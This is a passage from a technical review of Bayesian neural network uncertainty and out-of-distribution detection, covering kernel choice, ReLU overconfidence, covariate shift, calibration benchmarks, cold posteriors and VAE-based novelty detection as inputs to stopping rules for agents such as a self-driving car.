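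D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give an extreme example. A model allows only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and $g$ generates the data. Once the data have ruled out $h$, no uncertainty about the function remains at any input, including inputs unlike any in the data. This certainty is justified if one of the two functions is correct. If the data instead came from a third function that matches $g$ only on familiar inputs, the agent would be wrong on unfamiliar ones and have no warning, even though its inference is exact. D'Angelo and Henning exclude this case by assuming throughout that the model contains the true function.

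### Exact inference with different kernels

A neural network can represent far more than two functions, so one might expect its posterior samples to disagree wherever there are no data. D'Angelo and Henning tested this on very wide networks, which behave like Gaussian processes and so allow exact inference. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2}$, the prior variance is the same everywhere and each observation reduces it only nearby. With enough data and a narrow kernel, the reduction at an input behaves like an estimate of how common that input is, so Bayesian uncertainty detects unusual inputs in this special case.

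The kernel of a wide ReLU network lacks both properties. Its prior variance grows with distance from the origin, and the link between two outputs depends on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them, so it does not simply fall with distance. A small calculation shows the effect. Put one observation at $(-2,-2)$ and one at $(2,2)$, with noise variance 0.02, and compare the RBF kernel with that of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and variance 1 for its weights and biases. The posterior standard deviations are:

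| Input | Distance to nearest observation | RBF | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,2)$ | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| $(0,0)$ | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| $(4,4)$ | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| $(2,-2)$ | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

The ReLU uncertainty still rises between the observations, which agrees with the reference posteriors that Foong and colleagues computed for two clusters. But it is 30% lower at $(0,0)$ than at $(4,4)$, although both points are equally far from the data. A threshold of 0.7 would stop the agent at $(4,4)$ but not at $(0,0)$.

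D'Angelo and Henning trained models on 20 points from two clusters around the same positions, then on a harder set of 50 points from two concentric rings. The centre of the rings and the gap between them contain no data. An RBF kernel and a network built from RBF units gave high uncertainty in both places, but ReLU networks did not. All the architectures fitted the data well, so their accuracy on familiar inputs would not have revealed the difference.

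Finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved similarly, as Henning and colleagues had also found. In a version of the two-cluster task with class labels, samples of a ReLU network with five hidden units disagreed little in some regions without data. Networks with cosine or RBF units behaved more like the RBF kernel, so a designer can build the desired uncertainty into a network, at least for two-dimensional inputs. The RBF network's uncertainty fell again far outside the rings, but a wider prior on the positions of its units would move that drop further out.

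Uncertainty away from the data depends on the prior over the weights as well as the type of unit. The same network fitted the same observations with either a prior whose variance shrinks with layer width or one whose variance stays fixed, but the two priors gave very different uncertainty away from those observations.

One reply is to choose a weight prior so that random networks drawn from it resemble samples from a Gaussian process that the designer likes. Several methods do this, and D'Angelo and Henning examined one of them, the ridgelet prior, with a network of 3,000 units. The designer has to specify a region of inputs where the networks should match the Gaussian process, and they failed to match it outside that region. With camera images, the designer would have to specify in advance a region that includes the unfamiliar ones, which D'Angelo and Henning compare to training on examples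 of them.

### Distance between images

An RBF kernel relies on distance, and ordinary distance between images is a poor guide to whether they show the same kind of thing. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to tell two handwritten digits apart from 1,000 images, then tested whether their uncertainty was higher on other digits and on pictures of clothing. The table gives the probability that a random unfamiliar image receives a higher score than a random familiar one, averaged over five pairs of digits:

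| Kernel | Other digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| RBF, narrow (length scale 1) | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, medium (length scale 5) | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The kernel with the theoretical justification did slightly worse on clothing than the one without. Some unfamiliar images were closer to the training images, pixel by pixel, than some test digits were. A narrow kernel therefore flags new examples of familiar digits, a wide one fails to flag some clothing, and no width in between avoids both errors.

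The ReLU result is also a reason not to read the paper too pessimistically, since exact inference with a common architecture detected clothing almost perfectly. But it gives no reason to expect the same on other inputs. D'Angelo and Henning searched two-dimensional slices of image space for the points where the ReLU process was most certain, and those points barely looked like digits. They suggest this kind of search as a test because no collection of unfamiliar datasets can cover everything outside the training distribution. They also warn against judging an approximation by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs, since the exact posterior may detect them poorly.

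Distance-aware networks try to measure distance better by applying something like an RBF kernel to the features in the last hidden layer and constraining the earlier layers so that inputs that are far apart keep different features. This targets the weakness of the last-layer Laplace approximation, which cannot react to an obstacle that the earlier layers have discarded. But it does not settle which differences the features should preserve. If they preserve every difference in brightness, a black ceiling will trigger a stop. If training teaches the network to ignore whatever did not matter in the first building, it may ignore a new obstacle too. D'Angelo and Henning think a distance suited to images might solve their problem with digits, but they did not test one.

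### Generalisation against detection

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good generalisation can conflict with high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Their example is a sine wave observed at 35 points over about two periods. A periodic kernel encodes the knowledge that the wave repeats, while an RBF kernel encodes only that it is smooth. With the periodic kernel, an exact observation at $x = 0$ also determines the value one period away and a thousand periods away, so the uncertainty at those points is zero. The periodic kernel had an average test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel, though the spreads around these averages overlapped. It also had the higher log evidence ($-23.5$ against $-27.6$), so a designer who chose between the priors by their evidence would pick the one under which uncertainty stays low outside the data.

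This is a strong objection to using Bayesian uncertainty to detect novelty. It is weaker against the stopping proposal, which needs uncertainty only where predictions may be wrong. If the wave repeats, the periodic model's confidence is correct and an alarm would be false. A prior under which ceiling colour has no effect on collisions would likewise remove false alarms for the car. The danger is that the data cannot test such assumptions outside the observed range. If the wave stopped repeating just beyond the last observation, the evidence would still favour the periodic kernel, and the agent would carry on with full confidence.

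### ReLU networks far from the data

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear within each. An input that moves away from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters a region that extends to infinity, where the network's outputs change at a constant rate. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the predicted probability of one class therefore approaches 1 in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights.

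With two classes and a single weight of 2, for instance, the network's probability for the first class is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}},$$

which is 88% at $x = 1$, 99.8% at $x = 3$ and practically 100% from there on. Refusing to answer when confidence is low does not help, because confidence is highest where the data are furthest away. Dividing the outputs by a constant, a common way to calibrate a classifier, only moves the same problem further out.

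A distribution over the weights limits this confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed two-class networks with a Gaussian over the weights. If the single weight has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the average prediction is approximately $1/(1+e^{-z})$ with

$$z = \frac{mx}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\tau^2x^2}}.$$

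For large $x$, the numerator and the denominator both grow in proportion to $x$, so $z$ approaches $m/(\tau\sqrt{\pi/8})$. With $m = 2$ and $\tau = 1$, the confidence levels off at 96%. A Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough to produce such a limit. A wider prior lowers the limit but also makes the network less confident on familiar inputs.

Whether such a limit is enough for a stopping rule depends on how much worse a crash is than a stop. If the confident class is "no collision", the remaining 4% probability of a collision is far above the 0.1% threshold that applies when a crash is a thousand times as bad as a stop. The Bayesian car would therefore stop, whereas a car with an ordinary network would drive on. With $\tau = 0.25$, the remaining probability is about three in a million, so the Bayesian car would drive on too. The theorem guarantees a limit below 100%, but not one low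 enough to make the car stop, and it applies only to classification with two classes.

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same three researchers removed the remaining confidence by making the variance grow faster. They extend the trained network with a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many extra ReLU units spread along each input dimension. For one dimension, its variance at distance $x$ from the origin is proportional to $x^3/3$. If we add $x^3/3$ to the variance in the example with $\tau = 1$, the confidence falls to 63% at $x = 100$ and 54% at $x = 1{,}000$, and approaches 50% as $x$ grows. With more than two classes, the class probabilities approach equality. The addition needs no retraining and leaves the network's mean output unchanged.

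But the extra variance grows with distance from the origin, and Kristiadi and colleagues assume the data lie near the origin. It therefore adds little uncertainty in a gap between two clusters close to the origin, or in the empty centre of a ring of data around it. To let the process adapt to the data, they also propose applying it to the network's internal features.

Distance from the origin has limited relevance for camera images because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to such bounded inputs, although one can still find noise images on which a ReLU network is highly confident. To reduce this confidence, they train the network to give every class the same probability on noise images, searching near each one for the variant that makes the network most confident. This also reduced confidence on unrelated image datasets,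 but the reduction came from extra training examples, not from a distribution over the weights.

### When a pattern in the inputs breaks

Networks with exact posteriors can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs because some of their weights remain as random as they were before training. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) compared an ordinary neural network with a Bayesian one whose nearly exact posterior was sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The Bayesian one was about five percentage points more accurate on the original photographs. When the photographs were pixelated, it classified 44% correctly and the ordinary network 69%, although people could still easily recognise the objects.

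The simplest cause is a pixel that is black in every training image, like those in the corners of pictures of handwritten digits. The network multiplies its value, zero, by a weight, so the weight has no effect on any training prediction and, with an independent prior for each weight, keeps exactly its prior distribution. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets it to zero. If noise later brightens the pixel, the ordinary network ignores it, but every network sampled from the posterior multiplies it by a different random weight. In one of the paper's settings the prior variance is 1/100. If a hundred such pixels change from 0 to 1, their combined contribution to each unit of the first layer has a standard deviation of

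$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.01} = 1.$$

The same problem arises with pixels that aren't black if the training inputs satisfy any exact linear relation, such as two features that always add up to the same number. The combination of weights that would respond to an input that breaks the relation keeps its prior distribution. Izmailov and colleagues proved this for fully connected layers and, using small patches of the image, for convolutional layers. Shifting or rotating a digit mostly preserves the relations between neighbouring pixels and reduced accuracy relatively little, while noise breaks them all. On clean handwritten digits, a fully connected network with the nearly exact posterior, a mean-field network and an ordinary one all scored about 98%. With noise added, they scored 43%, 63% and 71% respectively.

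For an alarm, the same mechanism could be useful. The sampled networks disagree because the data never settled what to do when the relation fails, which is exactly the situation in which the proposal wants them to disagree. Consider a simplified version of the coin game, in which the agent estimates the value of a situation as

$$y = w_1 \times (\text{coin position}) + w_2 \times (\text{wall position}).$$

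In 100 training examples the two positions are always equal, half of the time at $-1$ and half at 1. Let the noise and both priors have variance 1. The data determine $w_1 + w_2$ quite precisely but contain no information about $w_1 - w_2$, in other words about whether the coin or the wall matters. The standard deviation of the estimate is then:

| Posterior | Coin and wall both at 1 | Coin at 0, wall at 1 |
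|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Mean-field | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The exact posterior becomes more uncertain when the coin moves, which gives a clear warning. The mean-field approximation protects accuracy here but removes that warning. It becomes slightly more confident, because it cannot represent that only the sum of the weights is known. Izmailov and colleagues likewise conclude that mean-field inference is generally harmed less by broken relations, but not with black pixels, where the weight is independent of the others.

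In a deep network the warning is less reliable than in this example. Random weights can push a ReLU network's average prediction towards a wrong class, whereas their effects cancel out in a linear model. Izmailov and colleagues found that, on average, the nearly exact posterior gave better-calibrated predictions on altered photographs than a single ordinary network. Its predictions were worse calibrated for some severe alterations, such as pixelation, because its extra uncertainty did not make up for its extra errors. They also object to using Bayesian networks only to detect unfamiliar images, because good uncertainty estimates should not be very high for a picture that is still easy to recognise. As in the black ceiling problem, an agent with such a posterior might stop for a few bright specks in the corner of its camera image.

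Their remedy is a prior matched to the inputs. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the weights into each unit of the first layer receive the prior

$$\mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \varepsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. In a direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\varepsilon$, so the weights there stay close to zero. This made the Bayesian networks considerably more accurate on noisy images and roughly competitive with deep ensembles, though they still did worse than an ordinary network when the contrast of the photographs changed. It did not help when the researchers added ten pixels that revealed the correct digit during training but not in the test, because those pixels varied a lot in the training data and therefore received a wide prior.

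The same prior would weaken the signal to stop in the coin example. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the exact standard deviation when the coin moves falls from 0.71 to 0.05, below its value in familiar levels. Using this prior amounts to assuming that new combinations of features don't affect the outcome. That is correct for noise in the corner of an image but wrong for a coin that has moved, and the training inputs look the same in both cases.

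## How reliable the estimates have proved under distribution shift

Most measurements of uncertainty on data that differ from the training set use models that classify images or answer questions but take no actions. Researchers can quickly test one trained model on thousands of labelled cases, and a wrong answer does no damage.

### Three tests

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Researchers sort the $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and compute

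$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ predictions with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_m$. Suppose that a classifier makes 80 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 20 with 60% confidence, of which 70% are right. Its calibration error is $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 10 = 6$ percentage points. To test a shift, researchers add blur or noise to the test images in steps of increasing severity and check whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy.

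A stopping rule needs more than a low calibration error. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model with the same confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated if that confidence equals its accuracy, but its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

D'Angelo and Henning reported the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for digits and clothing. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the model is usually more certain about the unfamiliar inputs.

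AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but an agent has to use one. Suppose one detector scores 80% of unfamiliar inputs above every familiar input but can't separate the remaining 20% from familiar inputs. Another scores every unfamiliar input above 80% of familiar inputs but can't separate unfamiliar inputs from the other 20% of familiar ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, however, the first catches 81% of unfamiliar inputs and the second only 25%.

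In selective prediction, the model abstains whenever its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage at 1% risk is the largest share of questions it can answer while getting at most 1% of those answers wrong. This is the closest of these tests to a stopping rule, because it does not penalize a model for answering an unfamiliar question correctly.

### Calibration as images get worse

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared the main methods on images, text and ad-click records in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Every method's calibration got worse as the data moved further from the training set, and good calibration on familiar data did not reliably predict good calibration on shifted data. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's outputs by a constant chosen on familiar data, worked well on those data but did worse than other methods as the shift grew. Mean-field variational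 networks looked promising on small images, but the researchers found them hard to train on ImageNet and with recurrent networks for text. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks were often enough.

Variational training has since become practical on ImageNet. Shen and colleagues trained an image classifier with 26 million weights using IVON, a variational optimiser that resembles Adam, and measured a calibration error of 2.2 percentage points. The calibration error was 6.6 points when they trained the same network with AdamW and 3.8 with SGD, ordinary gradient descent on small batches. The network trained with IVON was also slightly more accurate than the other two.

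Shen and colleagues compared more methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One of these methods, SWAG, fits a bell curve to the weights reached near the end of ordinary training. The last two columns of the table give the AUROC for photographs of house numbers and flowers. They did not include the ensembles in those two comparisons.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, flowers |
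|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.9% | 4.0 | 0.867 | 0.863 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 5.3 | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| Laplace, last layer | 91.5% | 3.3 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.8 | 0.880 | 0.878 |
| SWAG | 92.5% | 2.4 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.8 | 0.892 | 0.890 |
| Ensemble of five SGD networks | 93.6% | 1.4 | – | – |
| Ensemble of five IVON networks | 94.4% | 2.9 | – | – |

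Bayes by Backprop was worse calibrated than ordinary training, while IVON was much better. Both use the mean-field approximation, which fits an independent bell curve to each weight, so some of the disappointing early results for variational networks probably came from the optimiser rather than the approximation. The ensemble of IVON networks was the most accurate model but was worse calibrated than a single IVON network, perhaps because averaging several well-calibrated models makes the result underconfident. Sampling doesn't always improve calibration. With a small network on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, IVON had a calibration error of 6.0 points when averaging 64 samples but 2.0 when using only the mean weights, the same as SGD.

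These calibration figures are for familiar images. When Shen and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity, IVON did best at the low levels, but at the high levels SWAG was clearly better and IVON was only about as good as the other Bayesian methods. As in 2019, the ranking on familiar images did not hold under a strong shift. The version of SWAG tested keeps some correlations between weights, which IVON ignores, but the experiment doesn't show whether this explains SWAG's advantage at the high levels.

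Corruptions such as blur and noise are accidental, and deliberately chosen inputs can also make an uncertainty estimate misleading.

### Separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones

In the paper's table, SWAG is within a few thousandths of IVON at separating house numbers and flowers from CIFAR-10 photographs, although the paper describes IVON as consistently better. IVON's gain over ordinary training with SGD is also modest. A random house number gets a higher uncertainty score than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 89% of the time with IVON and 87% with SGD.

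The gain might be larger with little training data, when many different networks fit equally well. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks on 500 to 5,000 handwritten digits and tested them on clothing, Japanese characters, letters in various fonts and characters from 50 alphabets. They also trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, this time starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet, and tested on house numbers, scenes, textures and photographs of other classes. The Bayesian scores used 500 sampled networks. Averaged over the four unfamiliar datasets in each case, the AUROC was:

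| Training data | Ordinary network, entropy | Bayesian, total entropy | Bayesian, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 digits | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 digits | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 digits | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 5,000 photographs | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Trained on 500 digits, the ordinary network did worse than guessing on the characters from 50 alphabets. Its AUROC was 0.15, so it was usually more certain about a foreign character than about a digit. The Bayesian network avoided this, but it was also a better classifier, with an accuracy of 93% against 84%. Raina and Schmah had tuned its prior and trained the ordinary network without one, so some of its advantage may come from less overfitting rather than from sampling the weights. The ordinary network's AUROC on the foreign characters rose to 0.99 when they instead measured how far its raw outputs for a new image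 were from those for the nearest training images.

The results for photographs are worse for the stopping proposal. Mutual information, which isolates disagreement between the sampled networks, did much worse than the entropy of a single ordinary network, and on textures its AUROC was 0.56, close to chance. Total entropy did slightly better than the ordinary network, so averaging the predictions did no harm, but their disagreement carried little information. One possible reason is that the prior came from the pretrained weights and kept the sampled networks close together. Many designers would also start from a pretrained network because, like Raina and Schmah, they lack data. The best score for photographs measured confidence by the largest raw output after averaging the outputs over the posterior.

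Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they look much like the training data. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, trained a mean-field variational network to sort chest X-rays into pneumonia, COVID-19 and no findings, using about 40,000 images. An extra training loss favored low uncertainty for correct predictions and high uncertainty for wrong ones. On 8,500 X-rays that showed five other conditions, such as a collapsed lung, the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was only 0.71, and recalibration raised it to 0.75.

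The way Xu and colleagues collected the images may have made this test harder. The X-rays without findings and those with the five other conditions came from the same public archive, while the pneumonia and COVID-19 images came from others. If the network partly learned to recognise the archive, a collapsed lung would look like a healthy one to it. Xu and colleagues say they can't fully rule out such effects.

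Xu and colleagues, citing earlier evaluations, describe variational networks as often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, but their own results on familiar X-rays mostly show underconfidence. Before they added an extra loss term, the network was 95% accurate, yet only 43% of its predictions were either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. At most 5% of predictions can have been wrong and certain, so at least 52% were correct but uncertain. An agent that used this uncertainty threshold would stop unnecessarily in more than half of all cases. An ordinary network with Monte Carlo dropout scored 63% on the same measure, although it was slightly less accurate. With the extra loss term, the variational network scored 90%. Xu and colleagues conclude that variational inference does not by itself align uncertainty with correctness.

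### Abstaining from questions about pictures

Wieczorek and colleagues tested selective prediction on models that answer questions about photographs, such as whether a pedestrian light shows walk, by choosing among 3,129 answers. They fine-tuned the models with either AdamW or IVON. For the IVON version, they drew 64 sets of weights and subtracted one standard deviation from the mean probability of the most likely answer. This resembles the rule $\mu - \beta\sigma$ that McAllister's car uses, with $\beta = 1$.

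On familiar questions, the largest model tested was about 79% accurate with either optimiser. With a perfect confidence score, it could therefore answer about 80% of questions while getting 1% of its answers wrong. At that error rate, it could actually answer 32% with AdamW and 37% with IVON. The researchers also gave the model one point for each right answer, deducted 100 for each wrong one and gave nothing for abstaining, with the confidence threshold for answering chosen on separate data. The model scored 18 points per hundred questions with AdamW and 23 with IVON.

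Most of the increase in coverage from 32% to 37% came from IVON's mean weights, which alone gave 35% in a single pass. Averaging 64 sampled networks raised this to 36%, and subtracting the standard deviation, which measures how much the networks disagree, added the last point. On a second task, judging whether statements about photographs are true, the mean weights did worse than AdamW (31% against 41%). Averaging samples raised coverage to 48%, and subtracting the standard deviation again added about one point. Variational training improved abstention on both tasks, but designers who expect the benefit to come from disagreement should check how much it contributes.

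To create a shift, they mixed in questions from AdVQA, a dataset with the same kind of photographs but harder questions. The table gives the coverage of the largest model at 1% risk:

| Share of AdVQA questions | AdamW | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.2% | 37.3% |
| 10% | 25.4% | 30.2% |
| 33% | 11.0% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| 67% | 2.6% | 6.5% |

IVON's lead over AdamW in coverage stays at four to five percentage points as coverage falls sharply for both models. Wieczorek and colleagues note that IVON's relative advantage grows, and they suggest that variational training may be fundamentally more robust to unfamiliar data. That reading is generous, because when two thirds of the questions are from AdVQA, IVON's coverage is two and a half times AdamW's but both models have to abstain from more than nine questions in ten. For questions about numbers, IVON's coverage falls from 13.2%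 to 1.1% when only a third of the questions are from AdVQA.

The researchers also chose each threshold using the correct answers to the mixed questions, so that they could compare methods fairly. They describe this as a weakness of the measure. An agent would have to choose its threshold in advance, so the table shows how well confidence ranks the answers after a shift but doesn't measure how safe a fixed threshold would be.

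Wieczorek and colleagues also found that coverage at low risk started to decline before accuracy did during fine-tuning, with both optimisers. Engineers who stop training when accuracy peaks may therefore end up with a model whose uncertainty estimates are a worse guide to when it should abstain. The researchers instead stopped at the highest average coverage for risks from 1% to 5%, but they write that overconfidence remains a problem.

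### Sensitivity to settings

The quality of a variational network's uncertainty depends heavily on its hyperparameters. In *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, Koermer and Klein (2025) trained small networks on noisy data from two simple curves. For each curve, they tried 750 combinations of seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, prior width and number of hidden units. They scored the prediction intervals by their width plus a penalty for every true value that fell outside. The best networks described the data well, while the one with the worst intervals predicted a flat line with a very wide spread.

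The learning rate mattered most. It explained 12% to 19% of the variation in interval quality on its own, and 74% to 76% when its interactions with other settings were included. The width of the prior explained only 3% to 4% on its own but 40% to 47% with interactions. Designers therefore can't tune one setting at a time, or assume that a learning rate that worked for another network will give sensible uncertainty in theirs. The best prior width also differed between the two curves.

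The test points came from the same range as the training points, so the experiment does not show how the settings affect uncertainty outside that range.

### Cold posteriors

One of the seven settings was a multiplier $\gamma$ on the divergence from the prior, so that training minimised

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \mathbf{w})] + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}[q_\theta(\mathbf{w}) \,\|\, p(\mathbf{w})].$$

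With $\gamma = 1$ this is the negative ELBO. If the family of distributions is flexible enough, the best $q_\theta$ for other values is proportional to

$$p(\mathbf{w})\,p(\mathcal{D} \mid \mathbf{w})^{1/\gamma},$$

so $\gamma = 0.1$ has the same effect as counting every training example ten times. The result is a tempered posterior, usually called "cold" if $\gamma$ is below 1, because lowering the temperature of a physical system also concentrates it in its most probable states. Some versions sharpen the prior in the same way. In IVON, setting $\lambda$ to ten times the number of training examples does the same as $\gamma = 0.1$.

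Koermer and Klein varied $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 10. Smaller values gave more accurate predictions and better intervals for both curves, on average over the other settings. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues had drawn attention to the effect in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), where networks sampled from a cold posterior predicted better than those sampled from the ordinary posterior.

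If the prior and the likelihood were right and the posterior exact, $\gamma = 1$ would give the best predictions on average, so a benefit from cooling is evidence that at least one of these assumptions fails. Koermer and Klein told their networks exactly how much noise the data contained, which rules out the likelihood as the cause in their experiment and leaves the prior, the mean-field approximation and the optimisation. The prior is a likely cause, because they let its mean range from $-2$ to 2, and reducing the weight of a bad prior is bound to help. With real photographs the likelihood may be wrong too. For instance, if people selected clear images with reliable labels, the data would contain less noise than the model assumes.

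Cooling is not always necessary. In their image experiments, Shen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to the number of training examples (equivalent to $\gamma = 1$) and still got well-calibrated predictions.

Cooling is risky for a stopping rule because it shrinks the disagreement that the rule depends on. In the earlier example with one weight, the posterior precision was $1 + 20 = 21$, and the prediction at $x = 10$, far from the data, had a standard deviation of 2.2. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the precision rises to $1 + 200 = 201$ and the standard deviation falls to 0.71, so an agent that stops when the standard deviation exceeds 1 would no longer stop at $x = 10$. Designers would not notice this because they usually choose $\gamma$ by how well the model predicts familiar data, where a narrower posterior can be an improvement.

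### When actions determine the next input

In all of these experiments the researchers chose the test inputs, whereas an agent's actions partly determine what it sees next. If the car confidently mistakes a glass door for an open passage, it drives towards the door, and its next images show the glass from closer and closer. These images may be less familiar than the first, so the score may rise as the car approaches. To prevent a crash, it must rise early enough for the car to stop. AUROC does not measure this, because it counts an alarm one frame before the crash the same as one two seconds before.

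Stopping a car also differs from declining a question, because the car keeps seeing the strange object that made it stop, while a model that declines moves on to a new question. The car's uncertainty score will probably stay high until somebody moves the object or the car, so a small share of unfamiliar scenes could take up most of its running time.

An agent that searches for good actions may also find its model's mistakes more often than a random test would. Suppose that the car's network is confidently wrong about 1% of action sequences, which it predicts to be the safest of all although they end in a crash. A test on random sequences would find an error rate of 1%. But if the car compares 100 independent candidates and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, at least one of the bad sequences is among them with probability

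$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63,$$

and the car will choose it. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation does not help here, because the sampled networks agree.

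## Detecting novelty by modelling observations and dynamics

An agent can also detect unfamiliar situations by learning what its camera normally shows, or what normally follows each action, and stopping when it observes something else. This doesn't require comparing predictions from different weights, but the designer has to train a separate model, because the posterior over a collision predictor's weights doesn't include one. A common model for images also uses variational inference, but to infer a description of each image instead of a distribution over weights.

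### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, describes each image $x$ by a short list of numbers $z$, called latent variables. McAllister and colleagues trained one for their car that reduces a colour image of 64 by 36 pixels (6,912 values) to 32 latent variables. The prior for each latent variable is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A network called the decoder turns $z$ into a distribution over images, $p_\theta(x \mid z)$. One latent variable might come to represent the width of the corridor and another the colour of the floor, although nobody assigns these meanings.

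The probability of an image is the average of $p_\theta(x \mid z)$ over the prior, and this integral is as intractable as the one over network weights. A second network, the encoder, therefore approximates the posterior over $z$ by outputting a mean and a standard deviation for each latent variable. Training adjusts both networks to maximise a lower bound:

$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x)}\left[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[q_\phi(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\right].$$

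This is the ELBO again, with $z$ in place of the weights and one image in place of the training set. The first term is high if the decoder can rebuild the image from latent variables that are likely under the encoder's distribution. The second term keeps that distribution close to the prior. Bayes by Backprop fits one distribution over the weights to the whole dataset, whereas the encoder produces a new distribution over $z$ for each image in a single pass. Each encoder and decoder weight normally has a single value, so a VAE represents uncertainty about what an image contains but not about the weights.

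### Stopping when an image is improbable

The simplest stopping rule based on a VAE halts the agent whenever $-\mathcal{L}(x)$ exceeds a threshold. With a plain autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds images without probability distributions, a similar rule halts the agent when the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction exceeds a threshold. If the VAE's decoder assumes bell-curve noise of fixed width, the first term of its bound is a negative multiple of this squared difference, plus a constant. The two rules then differ mainly by the divergence term.

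Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, put a plain autoencoder on a robot that steered by camera. They argued that ensembles, the bootstrap and dropout may not give accurate uncertainty for inputs very different from the training data. When the autoencoder flagged an image as novel, the robot switched to a cautious behaviour that did not rely on the learned network, rather than halting. In familiar types of environment, it drove 50% faster than it could with the cautious behaviour alone. In novel ones, it could safely collect images for further training, so that those environments would become familiar.

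A test in a simulated warehouse gave more mixed results. In *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues trained a vehicle to drive around blue and dark red obstacles, then placed it among green ones with other shapes. They trained a VAE on 20,000 images of the familiar warehouse and scored each new image by dividing its bound by the highest bound for any familiar image. Both bounds are normally negative, so a less probable image gets a higher score. For instance, if the highest familiar bound is $-1{,}000$, a new image with a bound of $-3{,}000$ gets a score of 3.

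In about 70 runs among the green obstacles, some runs that ended in a crash had high scores, and very few of the other runs did. But several crashes had low scores. Schmoeller Roza and colleagues give three possible reasons: the vehicle had not trained enough, the detector was wrong, or the vehicle had hit something familiar, such as a wall. They scored only the last image of each run, so the experiment does not show whether an alarm would have come early enough to prevent the crash. The VAE also failed to reproduce the texture of the floor. That was harmless here, but they note it could matter if the floor had oil or large cracks.

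### Why unfamiliar images can get high likelihoods

The rule assumes that a model of familiar images gives unfamiliar ones a lower probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can be false. They trained Glow, a model that computes the exact likelihood of an image instead of a bound, on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the negative log-likelihood, in bits per pixel value, of new photographs from the same set and of pictures of house numbers. A lower score means a more probable image. The photographs averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the total for a house number was about 3,300 bits lower on average, and an alarm for improbable images would go off for the familiar photographs first.

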